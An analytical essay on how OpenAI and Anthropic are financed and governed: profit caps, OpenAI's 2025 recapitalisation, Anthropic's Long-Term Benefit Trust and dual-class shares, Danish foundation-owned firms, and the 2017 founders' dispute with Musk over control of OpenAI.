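The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold stakes in the partnership at one time. Only directors without stakes could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts. Reid Hoffman sat on the board while his charitable foundation was one of the first investors. The voting rule would have kept him out of those decisions only if his foundation's stake counted as his own.

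Employees could now own something whose value depended on the lab's success. This addressed Musk's complaint about YC stock, but it brought back the conflict of interest that Altman had used the stock to avoid.

### When a cap of 100 times binds

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above the cap going to the non-profit. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If her stake came to be worth $3 billion, the non-profit would get $2 billion. If it came to be worth $50 billion, the non-profit would get $49 billion, or 98%.

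But if the stake came to be worth $500 million, an extraordinary return of 50 times her money, she would keep all of it. TechCrunch pointed out at the time that the $10 million would have to generate $1 billion before the cap applied.

Suppose the investor's $10 million bought 1% of a company worth $1 billion. If she still owns 1%, her stake reaches the cap when the company is worth $100 billion. If new share sales have reduced her stake to 0.5%, the company has to be worth $200 billion. The charity's claim on the excess is therefore worth something only if the company has a chance of becoming one of the most valuable in the world.

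OpenAI's founders expected, if they succeeded, to create "orders of magnitude more value" than they would owe to investors and staff. Capping investors' returns at 100 times their investment would leave most of that value to the public if the founders were right, but would have almost no effect if OpenAI became only a good software company.

A cap also changes each side's incentive to take risks. Suppose the investor's return is capped at $1 billion and the charity receives anything above that. On a safe course the stake is certain to be worth $1 billion, while a riskier course offers an even chance of $2 billion or nothing. The stake's average value is the same either way, but the gamble would cut the investor's average return to $500 million and raise the charity's from nothing to $500 million. So a cap can make investors more cautious once they are close to it, but it gives the charity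 a financial reason to be less cautious. The charity's directors had a duty to the mission and were free to ignore that reason, but supporters who present the cap purely as a restraint on greed overlook it.

Later investors got different terms. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a blog post that pieces together the history, OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor. In 2021 Altman said it was in "single digits now", apparently for new investors. With a cap of nine times, a $10 million investment could return no more than $90 million, a limit that a merely successful start-up might reach.

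The Information and The Economist reported in 2023 that OpenAI had since loosened the caps, which would rise by 20% a year from 2025. After ten such increases, a cap of 100 times becomes about 619 times, and the investor with $10 million in the company can take out up to $6.2 billion. A cap of nine times becomes about 56 times. An investment that is below its cap and grows by less than 20% a year will never reach it.

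According to the blog post, OpenAI was a company that tended to negotiate profit caps, which is weaker than being a "capped-profit company". That seems fair, because the limits were terms in private contracts, and in 2019 OpenAI had kept the right to update its structure "as the world changes". The public was supposed to benefit from profits above the caps but had no part in the negotiations.

### Ordinary shares from October 2025

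The recapitalisation of October 2025 ended the caps. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation, and its business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation in which all shareholders hold the same kind of stock. When the deal closed, the Foundation held 26% of the shares, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside investor, held roughly 27%, which Fortune (2025) valued at about $135 billion. Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

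According to OpenAI, the Foundation has special rights to appoint every director of the company and to replace them at any time. Microsoft appoints none, although it owns slightly more of the company than the Foundation does.

At first, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would sit only on the Foundation's board. It presented the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance", but it also meant that most of the people with the power to dismiss the company's directors were company directors themselves.

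The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to "significant additional equity" if the share price has grown more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 17% a year. The number of shares it receives rises with the price. The warrant preserves a little of the old idea that the public should get a larger portion of the gains if the company is enormously successful.

### What the charity lost and gained

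Under the caps, the charity would have owned nearly all of the company's value above a certain amount, whereas it now owns about a quarter of the company, whatever the company is worth. For comparison, suppose the caps had entitled investors and staff to the first $1 trillion of the company's value and the charity to the rest. The $1 trillion figure is invented, because OpenAI negotiated the caps privately.

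| Value of the company | Charity's part under the caps | Charity's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | nothing | $130 billion |
| $852 billion | nothing | $222 billion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $520 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The charity is better off with ordinary shares below about $1.35 trillion, and would have received more under the caps above that. The warrant would narrow the gap in the last row, but sales of new shares would reduce the charity's 26% stake.

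Values like these are now plausible. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* gave Anthropic's expected valuation at its listing as $1.5 trillion. The charity's loss is also largest in the case the founders cared about most, in which AGI makes its owners richer than any company has ever been. The old terms would have sent most of that wealth to an organisation with a duty to humanity.

In exchange, the charity has assets it can use before AGI arrives. The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million. By year's end it held $140.2 billion in shares and rights to a further $26.8 billion, according to a tax filing described by the New York Times and quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The total exceeds the assets of Harvard or the Gates Foundation, and it has probably grown since with OpenAI's valuation.

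Very little of this has reached anyone yet, because it is held in shares rather than cash. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025), who chairs both boards, promised an initial $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no deadline. In 2025 the Foundation awarded about $41 million, and at that rate it would take about 600 years to award $25 billion. Over eight months of 2026 it approved $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构*, a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026). At that rate of approval, the $25 billion would take about 17 years.

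The change also gave the charity the same conflict of interest as a parallel charity that holds shares. While the lab was far below its caps, a profitable release earned the charity little or nothing, but now the charity gains from every one. OpenAI regards this as an advantage that aligns "long-term incentives around impact and growth". The arrangement suits a charity that wants to fund hospitals, but not one whose main job is to restrain the lab.

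Investors' legal position improved too. In 2019 they agreed that the mission came before their returns. The directors now have to balance the two, although California's attorney general said he had obtained concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized" (*Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Microsoft's earlier licence had excluded AGI, so the charity's board could have withheld the most important technology from it. Under the new deal, Microsoft has access to OpenAI's technology, including AGI, until 2032.

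The agreement made the company easier to finance by removing restrictions on raising capital and ending Microsoft's exclusive right to supply cloud computing. In June 2026 OpenAI said it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public but had not decided when (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*).

A stock market listing would not by itself take away the Foundation's right to appoint directors, but OpenAI would have a reason to weaken the charity's powers if buyers offered much less for shares in a company they could never control. A scholar who had compared OpenAI with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if OpenAI went back to the attorneys general and asked to change the 2025 terms.

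### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, separates control from money more thoroughly than OpenAI does. It is a public benefit corporation, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of its directors. The trust is a Delaware purpose trust, which serves a stated aim instead of named beneficiaries. It plays the same role as a controlling charity, but its special stock, Class T, carries no right to profits, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. If a release added $1 billion to each company's value, the OpenAI Foundation would gain about $260 million and the trust would gain nothing.

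Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains why the company wanted more than the benefit-corporation form, which leaves directors answerable only to shareholders. Anthropic expected AI to bring very large harms and benefits to people who never deal with the company, so it created a trust to act as a shareholder that looks after those people's interests. It did not expect the trust to interfere in everyday business.

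Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They serve one-year terms and elect their successors, and Anthropic has since added that they do so "in consultation with" the company. Vacancies have been a recurring problem. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a blog post by a critic, complained that the trust still had not replaced two of the first five trustees months after they left.

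By October 2026 the only one of those five still serving was the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The other trustees by then were Richard Fontaine, the head of a national-security think tank, Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. One seat was empty. The early trustees had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that the trust looked like a good governance body but "not an AI safety body", and the trustees' backgrounds support his view.

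The trust could at first elect one of the board's five directors, then two, then three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). The board later grew to seven, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, gave its appointees a majority.

The trust soon lost its majority when Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May 2026. It was still entitled to a majority, but in early October, about five months later, it had not filled his seat. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally has the deciding vote in a tie, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026).

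Investors can also change the trust, though it is unclear how easily. In 2023 Anthropic described three ways to do this: the trustees could agree a change with the board, they could agree one with the other shareholders, or a large enough supermajority of shareholders could act without the trustees. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained power. Anthropic called the arrangement an experiment and wanted a way out if it failed.

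People disagree about whether this exit is a strength. The paper that Fortune covered argued for Anthropic's model over OpenAI's and treated the investors' power to end the trust as the key difference. That power is appealing because trustees who choose their own successors could go badly wrong, and nobody else could correct them. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, another critical blog post, raises the opposite concern, that a trust shareholders can abolish may be unable to defy them when it matters. Much depends on the size of the supermajority and who holds the votes. The blogger known as loops found no override in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which was not public.

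Anthropic's listing moved much of the power from investors to the founders. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, provided for a single Class F share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that each founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The seven therefore own roughly 10% between them, and could give nearly all of it away while keeping the Class F votes.

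The Class F share lapses once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Until then, ordinary investors cannot outvote anyone. Amazon and Google, among others, hold stock with no vote unless the law requires one. Employees get Class E stock, which votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

If he is right, Anthropic has protected its mission much better against outside investors than against its own staff. Many of the staff believe in the mission, and the founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares. But the staff also build the systems and want them to succeed more than anyone else does, so an independent trust is most useful when it can overrule them, however sure they are that they mean well.

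### Novo Nordisk and other foundation-owned companies

OpenAI and Anthropic are too young to show how such structures work over decades, but Denmark has much older examples. A foundation controls Novo Nordisk, the maker of insulin and the weight-loss drug Wegovy, with about 28% of its shares and 77% of its votes. OpenAI's structure is very similar, since its non-profit also has a claim to about a quarter of the profits and firm control of the board. Foundations also control two other Danish companies, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk.

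In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), the Copenhagen economist Steen Thomsen and colleagues found that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. An earlier study by Thomsen and Caspar Rose, from 2004, found that listed Danish companies with foundation owners performed no worse financially than the rest. This result is surprising, because a foundation has no owners of its own to demand good results, and it suggests that investors can do well in a company they will never control.

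The evidence on survival is harder to interpret. Founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded, and a founder who cares about the company's long-term future may already have run it cautiously. Foundation-owned companies may therefore survive longer partly because they were stronger or more cautiously run before the foundation owned them. A controlling foundation can also refuse to sell, which prevents a takeover that would often end the company's separate existence, so some of the difference in survival may reflect this refusal more than better management.

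The comparison with AI labs has another weakness. Many Danish foundations have the company's prosperity among their purposes, so they fulfil their mission when the company does well. OpenAI's Foundation may have to stop its company from doing something profitable. The Novo Nordisk Foundation showed in 2025 that a foundation can act forcefully. After a disagreement over how to renew the company's board, the chairman and six other directors stepped down, and the foundation's own chairman took over. But the foundation wanted the company to respond faster because it had been losing ground to a competitor, so the episode is weak evidence of whether a foundation would replace a board to slow a company down.

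American examples are rare, partly because a 1969 tax law generally stops private foundations from holding more than 20% of a company's voting stock. The OpenAI Foundation is not a private foundation under that law, so it can control a company, which the Gates Foundation could not do.

Thomsen and Henry Hansmann, the legal scholar behind the theory of contract failure, also studied why some foundation-owned companies do better than others. They found higher profits where the foundation kept more distance from management, for instance by having different people on the two boards. A foundation that keeps its distance can judge managers' results without having made the decisions itself. When OpenAI adopted its new structure, seven directors sat on both the foundation's board and the company's. The Danish finding is about profits, but a charity that may have to forbid a profitable release needs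 this distance at least as much as one that only wants good dividends.

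## Could donations have paid for frontier research?

OpenAI's founders put a company under their charity because they believed that donors could not pay for AGI. They formed this belief in 2017 and acted on it in 2019, when research cost far less than it does in 2026 and the charity had received only a small part of what its donors had promised. The sums that labs spend in 2026 make the belief look obvious in hindsight.

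### A billion dollars promised, $137 million received

In October 2015 Altman suggested that Musk commit the first $100 million, according to The Verge. Altman hoped to have Bill Gates "locked down next week", but doubted that Mark Zuckerberg would donate, because Facebook had its own AI lab. This problem lasted, because many of the people rich enough to fund the charity already owned AI labs, as Musk later did.

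The $1 billion that the founders announced that December was not a budget. Two months later, Altman told Musk that salaries and the pace of growth Musk wanted would require more money than Altman had planned for. Musk agreed to give $20 million a year for three years. Altman would give $10 million a year and other donors $5 million a year, for a total of $105 million over the three years.

The charity did not receive that much either. Its tax returns show revenue of about $13 million in 2016 and $33 million in 2017, mostly from gifts and grants. The total was about $46 million, while the plan implied $70 million. Birchall counted $15.4 million from Musk in 2016, more than the charity's entire revenue that year. He presumably included money that YC Org had not yet passed on, or rent that Musk paid directly.

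In August 2017, during the founders' dispute over ownership, Musk told Birchall to keep withholding his next $5 million. Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs, according to OpenAI (2024). When Musk left the board in February 2018, OpenAI announced several new donors, including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Gabe Newell, who runs the games company Valve. The lab aimed to raise $100 million that year but raised just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*. Altman testified that the lab had been running "on a shoestring".

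OpenAI later published totals for everything the charity had raised:

| Gift | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash from all donors | $137 million |
| Musk's part of the cash | about $38 million |
| Computing credits and discounts from Microsoft | $50 million or more |
| Computing credits and discounts from Google | $50 million or more |
| Computing credits and discounts from Amazon | $1.8 million |

The cash comes to less than a seventh of the $1 billion. Musk had promised to cover whatever others did not provide. The others gave about $99 million, so his promise, taken literally, was for about $900 million. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's lawyer pressed him at the trial about the gap and about a 2023 post in which he said he had donated $100 million.

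Most of the shortfall therefore resulted from one man's decision, so it is poor evidence of how much philanthropy could have provided. If Musk had paid in full, the charity would have had as much money as Microsoft invested in 2019.

### The estimates of 2017 and 2018

In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that large computer clusters were worth having but mattered less than the ideas of top people. By June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from running big experiments quickly. Researchers had learned to run a single experiment on hundreds of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks. He thought that because of this, a cluster now had to be 10 to 100 times larger to be competitive, and that academic labs could no longer keep up with Google.

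In July he asked to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000. He expected the increase to cost at most $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have paid for that, since the total is a little over half of the charity's 2017 revenue.

Sutskever estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI groups, had around 100,000 GPUs. At the price he gave, about $2,700 per chip, matching that number would have cost OpenAI some $270 million, about twice the cash the charity ever raised. Running them would have cost more than $100 million a year.

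He also warned that spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, but he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". He did not explain how he reached that figure. In the same email he predicted that deep-learning hardware would become ten times faster every year for four or five years, which probably lowered his estimate. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion in all, which is 73 times the cash that donors have given it.

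Musk raised his estimate in December 2018, when he told the founders they needed "billions per year immediately". Nine days earlier, Altman had written to him that OpenAI should have enough money for about two years, "even with aggressive growth". The two statements are compatible, because a lab can afford to grow and still fall further behind Google. Altman may also have been counting on investors, since he had already sent Musk draft terms for the new company.

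### What the frontier costs now

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reported the spending from audited accounts, and the Financial Times confirmed it, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). In 2026 the company is on track to spend $45 billion more cash than it takes in, a shortfall about 80% larger than it had forecast, according to *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (The Information, 2026). With revenue of about $35 billion, that implies spending of roughly $80 billion.

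| Estimate or result | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sutskever, July 2017, all the hardware for AGI | under $10 billion |
| Musk, December 2018 | "billions per year" |
| OpenAI, 2019, total needed to build AGI | about $10 billion |
| OpenAI's spending in 2025 | $34 billion |
| OpenAI's computing plans, February 2026 | about $600 billion |
| OpenAI's computing plans, July 2026 | $856 billion |

The last two figures come from *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). At the 2025 rate, OpenAI would have spent Sutskever's $10 billion in less than four months, and all the cash its donors ever gave in about a day and a half. Even Musk's demand turned out to be low, though it must have sounded extravagant to a lab that had just raised $50 million.

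These totals overstate what a research charity would need, however, because much of the money pays for answering the questions of hundreds of millions of users, which a charity could have left to others. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it needed hundreds of billions of dollars, and might eventually need trillions, to make its services "broadly available to all of humanity".

Donors would also have to cover only the costs that customers' payments did not. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's operating loss in a recent quarter was about $13.5 billion, while Anthropic's was $567 million. A charity with Anthropic's income and costs would need about $2.3 billion a year in gifts, plus money to expand and cash to replace the shares that Anthropic gives its staff. That is far more than donors have ever given an AI lab, but a small fraction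 of $34 billion.

Using 2025 prices to defend OpenAI's 2019 decision is also a little circular, because OpenAI helped to raise those prices. In December 2024 it credited its own progress with encouraging "vibrant competition". If it had remained a modest charity, its rivals might have spent less, though Google had plenty of money and its own reasons to spend it.

A fairer test is how much money OpenAI used before its products took off. The company's first round brought in over $100 million. Microsoft then agreed to invest $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. Microsoft's $10 billion investment came only in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched. OpenAI therefore reached the frontier and released ChatGPT with a little over $3 billion from these investors.

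At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, reminded Altman that Stanford University had raised $3 billion (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The comparison is better than it first appears, because the sums are almost the same. But Stanford can ask generations of graduates for money, whereas OpenAI was a three-year-old lab that had just missed a target of $100 million. Altman answered that he did not believe he could get $200 billion into a non-profit through philanthropy. He was referring to the value of the OpenAI Foundation's shares, so he explained how the company had made the charity rich but did not address whether donations could have paid for the research in 2019.

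### Would donors have given more?

The founders disagreed about how much donations could raise. Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others, sent Musk a summary of Altman's views on 22 September 2017, two days after the talks about a for-profit collapsed. Altman saw a definite path to tens of millions of dollars but was unsure about anything beyond that. Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions.

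Zilis also reported that the move towards a for-profit had "irked" Holden Karnofsky, a leader of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. Karnofsky had potentially offered a larger gift if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but he had not firmly committed, and the $100 million Zilis mentioned was Altman's figure. His interest still shows that OpenAI's legal form could help it raise money as well as hinder it.

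The lab raised just under $50 million in 2018, which supports Altman's forecast, but it probably did not make the determined effort his colleagues had in mind. They showed Musk plans for raising more donations in November 2017, but Brockman's private notes from that month record that he and Sutskever wanted a for-profit. By August 2018 Altman was circulating terms for investors. A donor who heard about this had good reason to wait rather than give money when others were about to invest for a return. The lab had also just lost Musk, its best-known backer. With his continued support and an undivided effort, it could probably have raised a good deal more than $50 million a year.

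It is much harder to believe that OpenAI could have raised billions in donations. Brockman reported in January 2018 that people were much keener to invest than to donate, but he preferred investment himself. Microsoft provides better evidence because it both supported the charity and invested. It provided the charity with computing worth $50 million or more, then invested $1 billion in 2019 in return for profits of up to $20 billion. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft and other backers were not willing to give billions as charity. The chance of profit does not explain the whole difference, since OpenAI had better results to show by 2019 and Microsoft also gained the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, but it probably explains most of it.

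By 2026 no donor could keep up with the cost of frontier research. Even if the OpenAI Foundation could sell all the shares it held at the end of 2025 at their full value of $140.2 billion, the proceeds would cover OpenAI's current cash burn for only about three years.

### Computing, governments, customers and lenders

Besides cash, a charity could receive computing time, which technology companies can give at little cost because some of their machines would otherwise stand idle. In September 2016 Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing time over three years for $10 million. Its draft also required OpenAI to "evangelize" Microsoft's products, which Musk said made him feel nauseous. Microsoft dropped that condition within days and settled on $50 million, with either side free to leave at any time.

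This was generous by the standards of 2016. Spread over three years, it was worth about as much per year as the cluster Sutskever requested in 2017. But it is risky for a long research programme to depend on a supplier that can withdraw at any time, and the main suppliers were building AI themselves. Google gave at least $50 million in credits and discounts to a lab whose founders wanted to stop Google from winning, but it was unlikely to give enough for them to succeed.

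A government could afford much more. In July 2017 Brockman sketched a future for OpenAI in three stages: a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks in place of a date. Sutskever had just compared AI research to physics, which needs particle accelerators, and governments spend billions on those. AI charities receive much less public money. Ai2's 2025 grant, partly funded by Nvidia, is worth about $30 million a year, roughly OpenAI's revenue in 2017. A state that paid billions would also expect a say in how the lab used its results, and might want to keep them secret. Founders who feared that a single company would control AGI therefore had reason to be wary of government funding too.

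A charity may also sell what it makes, as Musk proposed in November 2015. Brockman told him the following May that "we may even generate revenue ourselves one day". OpenAI's sales in 2026 show how large that revenue could become. But a lab has to pay for a model before it can sell access to it, and OpenAI still spends far more than it earns. Andrej Karpathy, whom Musk had hired from OpenAI to work on Tesla's self-driving software, warned in January 2018 that building a product would "steal focus" from research. A lab that depends on sales needs to please customers and beat competitors, so it would give up part of the independence that was the reason for being a charity.

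Borrowing could cover the gap between spending and sales, but lenders want to be fairly sure of repayment. Suppose a lab has a 10% chance of success and will otherwise repay nothing. Someone who lends it $1 billion must ask for $10 billion back to break even on average. Microsoft got similar terms in 2019, when it put in $1 billion for a claim to $20 billion, which breaks even if the chance of full payment is 5%. A charity can borrow, but the IRS would probably have regarded a promise to repay 20 times the loan out of profits as an ownership stake. Dina reports that ordinary loans are expensive even for OpenAI today, because it has no rating from the major credit agencies.

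The founders also considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public. Musk refused to support it in January 2018, predicting "a massive loss of credibility", and Brockman replied that his thinking had moved the same way.

None of these sources alone could have matched Google's budget. Together with larger gifts, they might have kept a charity near the frontier until about 2021 or 2022. After that, it would have needed a product that sold very well or government funding.

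### A lab that does not lead

A charity would probably have lost the race to build AGI, as the founders' argument about capital shows, but it could still do useful work. In 2016, on revenue of about $13 million, OpenAI employed 52 people, published several papers and released Gym, a set of tools that researchers elsewhere could use to train and compare AI systems. It still relied on donations when its software won at Dota 2 the next year.

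Karpathy wrote that OpenAI might "in fact be making things worse" if it kept publishing but could not seriously compete. He thought it would be helping Google "for free", because a company that size could copy any advance and use it at once. Musk told Sutskever and Brockman that Karpathy was right.

The objection is a good one against a charity that publishes ways to make AI more powerful, but it fails against one that publishes ways to make AI safer, because that charity wants Google to copy its work. Some research falls in between, since a method that makes a model more reliable also makes it easier to sell. A charity would have to decide case by case what to publish, and it would be free to withhold a discovery because it has no investors waiting for a product.

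Ai2 and LawZero have chosen this smaller role, with budgets that donors and public agencies can meet. Their main handicap is limited access to the most capable models. Some dangers appear only in those models, which a small lab cannot build, so it has to study weaker ones or ask a company for permission to test its systems. Such access costs far less than a data centre, but the company can refuse it or withdraw it after an unwelcome result.

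## What the record shows about money, power and judgement

In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's founders agreed fairly easily that a charity might not be able to pay for the computers they wanted. Ten weeks later they fell out over who would own and run the company meant to raise the money.

### The talks of July to September 2017

On 13 July Brockman met Musk to discuss merging with a hardware start-up, and they ended up discussing OpenAI's structure. That night Brockman told Zilis that he and Sutskever shared Musk's doubts about staying a non-profit "for a number of reasons", which he did not list. OpenAI later published this message and many others from the talks. A week later Musk forwarded a news story about China's plans to lead the world in AI, calling it "Maybe another reason to change course". On 11 August, the evening of OpenAI's Dota 2 victory, Musk called this "the triggering event"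 and wrote that it was time for the next step.

Later in August, Zilis sent Musk seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever still wanted to settle. They were happy for him to spend more or less time on the company, provided his control rose or fell with it. Their firmest demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no one person would have absolute control of AGI. Musk could be in charge for the first two or three years, but after that he would have to share power, whatever happened to the other founders. Musk answered, "This is very annoying," and told Zilis to encourage them to start their own company.

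Brockman had wanted an equal split of the shares. By September he and Sutskever were proposing 51.20% for Musk and 11.01% each for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, according to an ownership table among the exhibits The Verge listed. The remaining 15.77% was presumably for employees. When they sent Musk a share table to approve, with notes on how much each of them could invest, he replied, "Guys, you are pushing too hard here." It is unclear whether this was the same table.

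According to OpenAI, Musk said he did not care about equity for himself but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. A 51.2% stake would be worth that much once the company was valued at about $156 billion, if he sold none of it and new investors did not dilute it. OpenAI's valuation in 2026 was more than five times that $156 billion. If OpenAI's account is right, Musk had a large financial motive too, though he meant to spend the money on the city.

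The founders also had to divide the board seats. Sutskever suggested three for Musk and one for each of the others, which would have produced a tie if they all opposed him. Musk wanted four seats, on a board that would grow to 12, or to 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world".

| Size of board | Musk's appointees | Musk's part of the vote | Musk and the other three founders together |
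|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% | 100% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% | 58% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 44% |

Musk's position was fairly modest, given that he expected to own half the company. He called 25% his "min comfort level" and added that if everyone else they had invited onto the board was against the founders, "we should probably lose".

However, Musk's influence would fall only if the board grew, and he proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree to add or remove a director. On a board of seven, a new director would need six votes, so any two of Musk's four appointees could block every candidate and preserve his majority indefinitely. Musk may have meant to give up control "quickly", as he wrote, but the rules would have let him keep it.

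The legal work went ahead anyway. On a call that month, Musk said it was "absolutely vital" not to lose the moral high ground. He also said he had never heard of a "B-corp", his term for a benefit corporation, until Altman mentioned it. Birchall registered one on 15 September.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk and Altman that they had been about to make their "final commitment" the day before, when they realised they had made a mistake. They wanted to work with Musk so much that they were willing to give up their equity and make themselves "easily firable". But they feared that he would gain "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" and would not give it up. He had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, although he also said he hated the job.

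Musk had argued that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because once the company was on track to build AGI it would matter more than any individual, and a threat to resign would no longer restrain him.

He replied nine minutes later that "discussions are over" and told them either to do something on their own or to continue with OpenAI as a non-profit. Altman replied only, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

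### Was the quarrel about legal form?

By September all four founders were willing to have a for-profit company, and Musk had registered one. They returned to the non-profit because they could not agree on who would control the company.

Even at the trial, Musk did not object to every kind of profit. Fortune (2026) reported that when OpenAI's lawyer asked him about his earlier testimony that a company with capped returns for investors would not break the founders' agreements, his answer began "It depends on how high". He objected to what OpenAI had become. When he learned in October 2022 of a $20 billion valuation, he texted Altman that he had provided most of the early funding and that "This is a bait and switch". Zilis wrote in August 2017 that Musk wanted to be in charge "to prevent this from going squirrely". That is a respectable reason, and the others gave a similar one for refusing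 him.

Altman told the jury that, in a "particularly hair-raising moment", the other founders asked Musk what would happen to his control if he died. According to Bloomberg, Altman recalled Musk saying that maybe he should pass it to his children. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* reports Brockman's testimony that no one person should have "full and absolute control over OpenAI". Both men were defendants with a great deal to lose, but the same objection appears in the September 2017 email, whose writers could not have known they would need it in court.

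Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, gave a similar account in *‘He wanted to be CEO’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), saying Musk seemed to want a "private fiefdom". His account adds little, because he admitted he "wasn't privy" to the talks and he owns part of OpenAI.

Musk's demands after the collapse are better evidence, and they suggest that he wanted more control of the charity as well as of the company. In early October, according to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever how Musk expected them to show their commitment to the charity. He would get two extra seats on its board, and they would promise to stay for a while and agree in writing not to poach its staff. OpenAI is describing its opponent, but a message Zilis sent Musk on 22 September supports part of the story. She wrote that the pair knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't "go off doing something else".

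Legal form still affected the quarrel in one way. A charity has no shares, so the founders had worked together for almost two years without deciding who owned most of OpenAI. In the email of 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that they thought the non-profit had succeeded partly because Altman acted as a "genuine counterbalance" to Musk. A majority shareholder would have removed that balance, and planning a company forced the founders to settle its ownership within a few weeks.

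### What the promise of equity did

In the same email, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that thinking about their financial return had kept them from pressing Musk on control. People rarely admit that money has clouded their judgement, and they did so to the men they most wanted to keep as partners, years before anyone sued.

Their change of position in the preceding weeks supports the confession. In August they had told Zilis that an ironclad limit on one person's power was non-negotiable. By 19 September they were ready to commit to a structure that, by their own account the next day, contained no such limit. They may have believed Musk's assurance that his control would be temporary, so the reversal does not prove that the shares changed their minds, though it is what one would expect if the shares had.

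The two founders also wrote in the email that they had kept quiet because they were "afraid of harming the relationship" and of losing Musk and Altman. OpenAI depended on Musk's donations, so they might have been just as timid if no shares had been on offer. Equity was probably one of several causes of their silence, though it is the one they connected directly to the question of control.

Under the September table, Altman would have received the same 11.01% stake as the other two men, but according to the email he "stood his ground" while they were ready to sweep the problem "under the rug". The stake evidently did not affect all three in the same way. Altman also wanted to be chief executive, though, so he had a personal reason to resist a structure that put Musk in charge.

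Brockman and Sutskever did not consent in the end, but the equity delayed their objection until almost the last day. If they had signed on 19 September, Musk would have had his majority. A researcher who notices a danger in a new model might have less time to reconsider than they did.

### "Financially, what will take me to $1B?"

Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal. In one entry, Brockman called the moment "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would "nuke" both "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

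Reporters disagree about when he wrote this. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) dates it to September 2017 and notes that the judge quoted it in her January 2026 order. Local News Matters gives August 2017, and Sherwood News' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman wanted a billion dollars* (2026) gives 21 August 2018. The 2018 date is almost certainly wrong, because Musk had left the board six months earlier.

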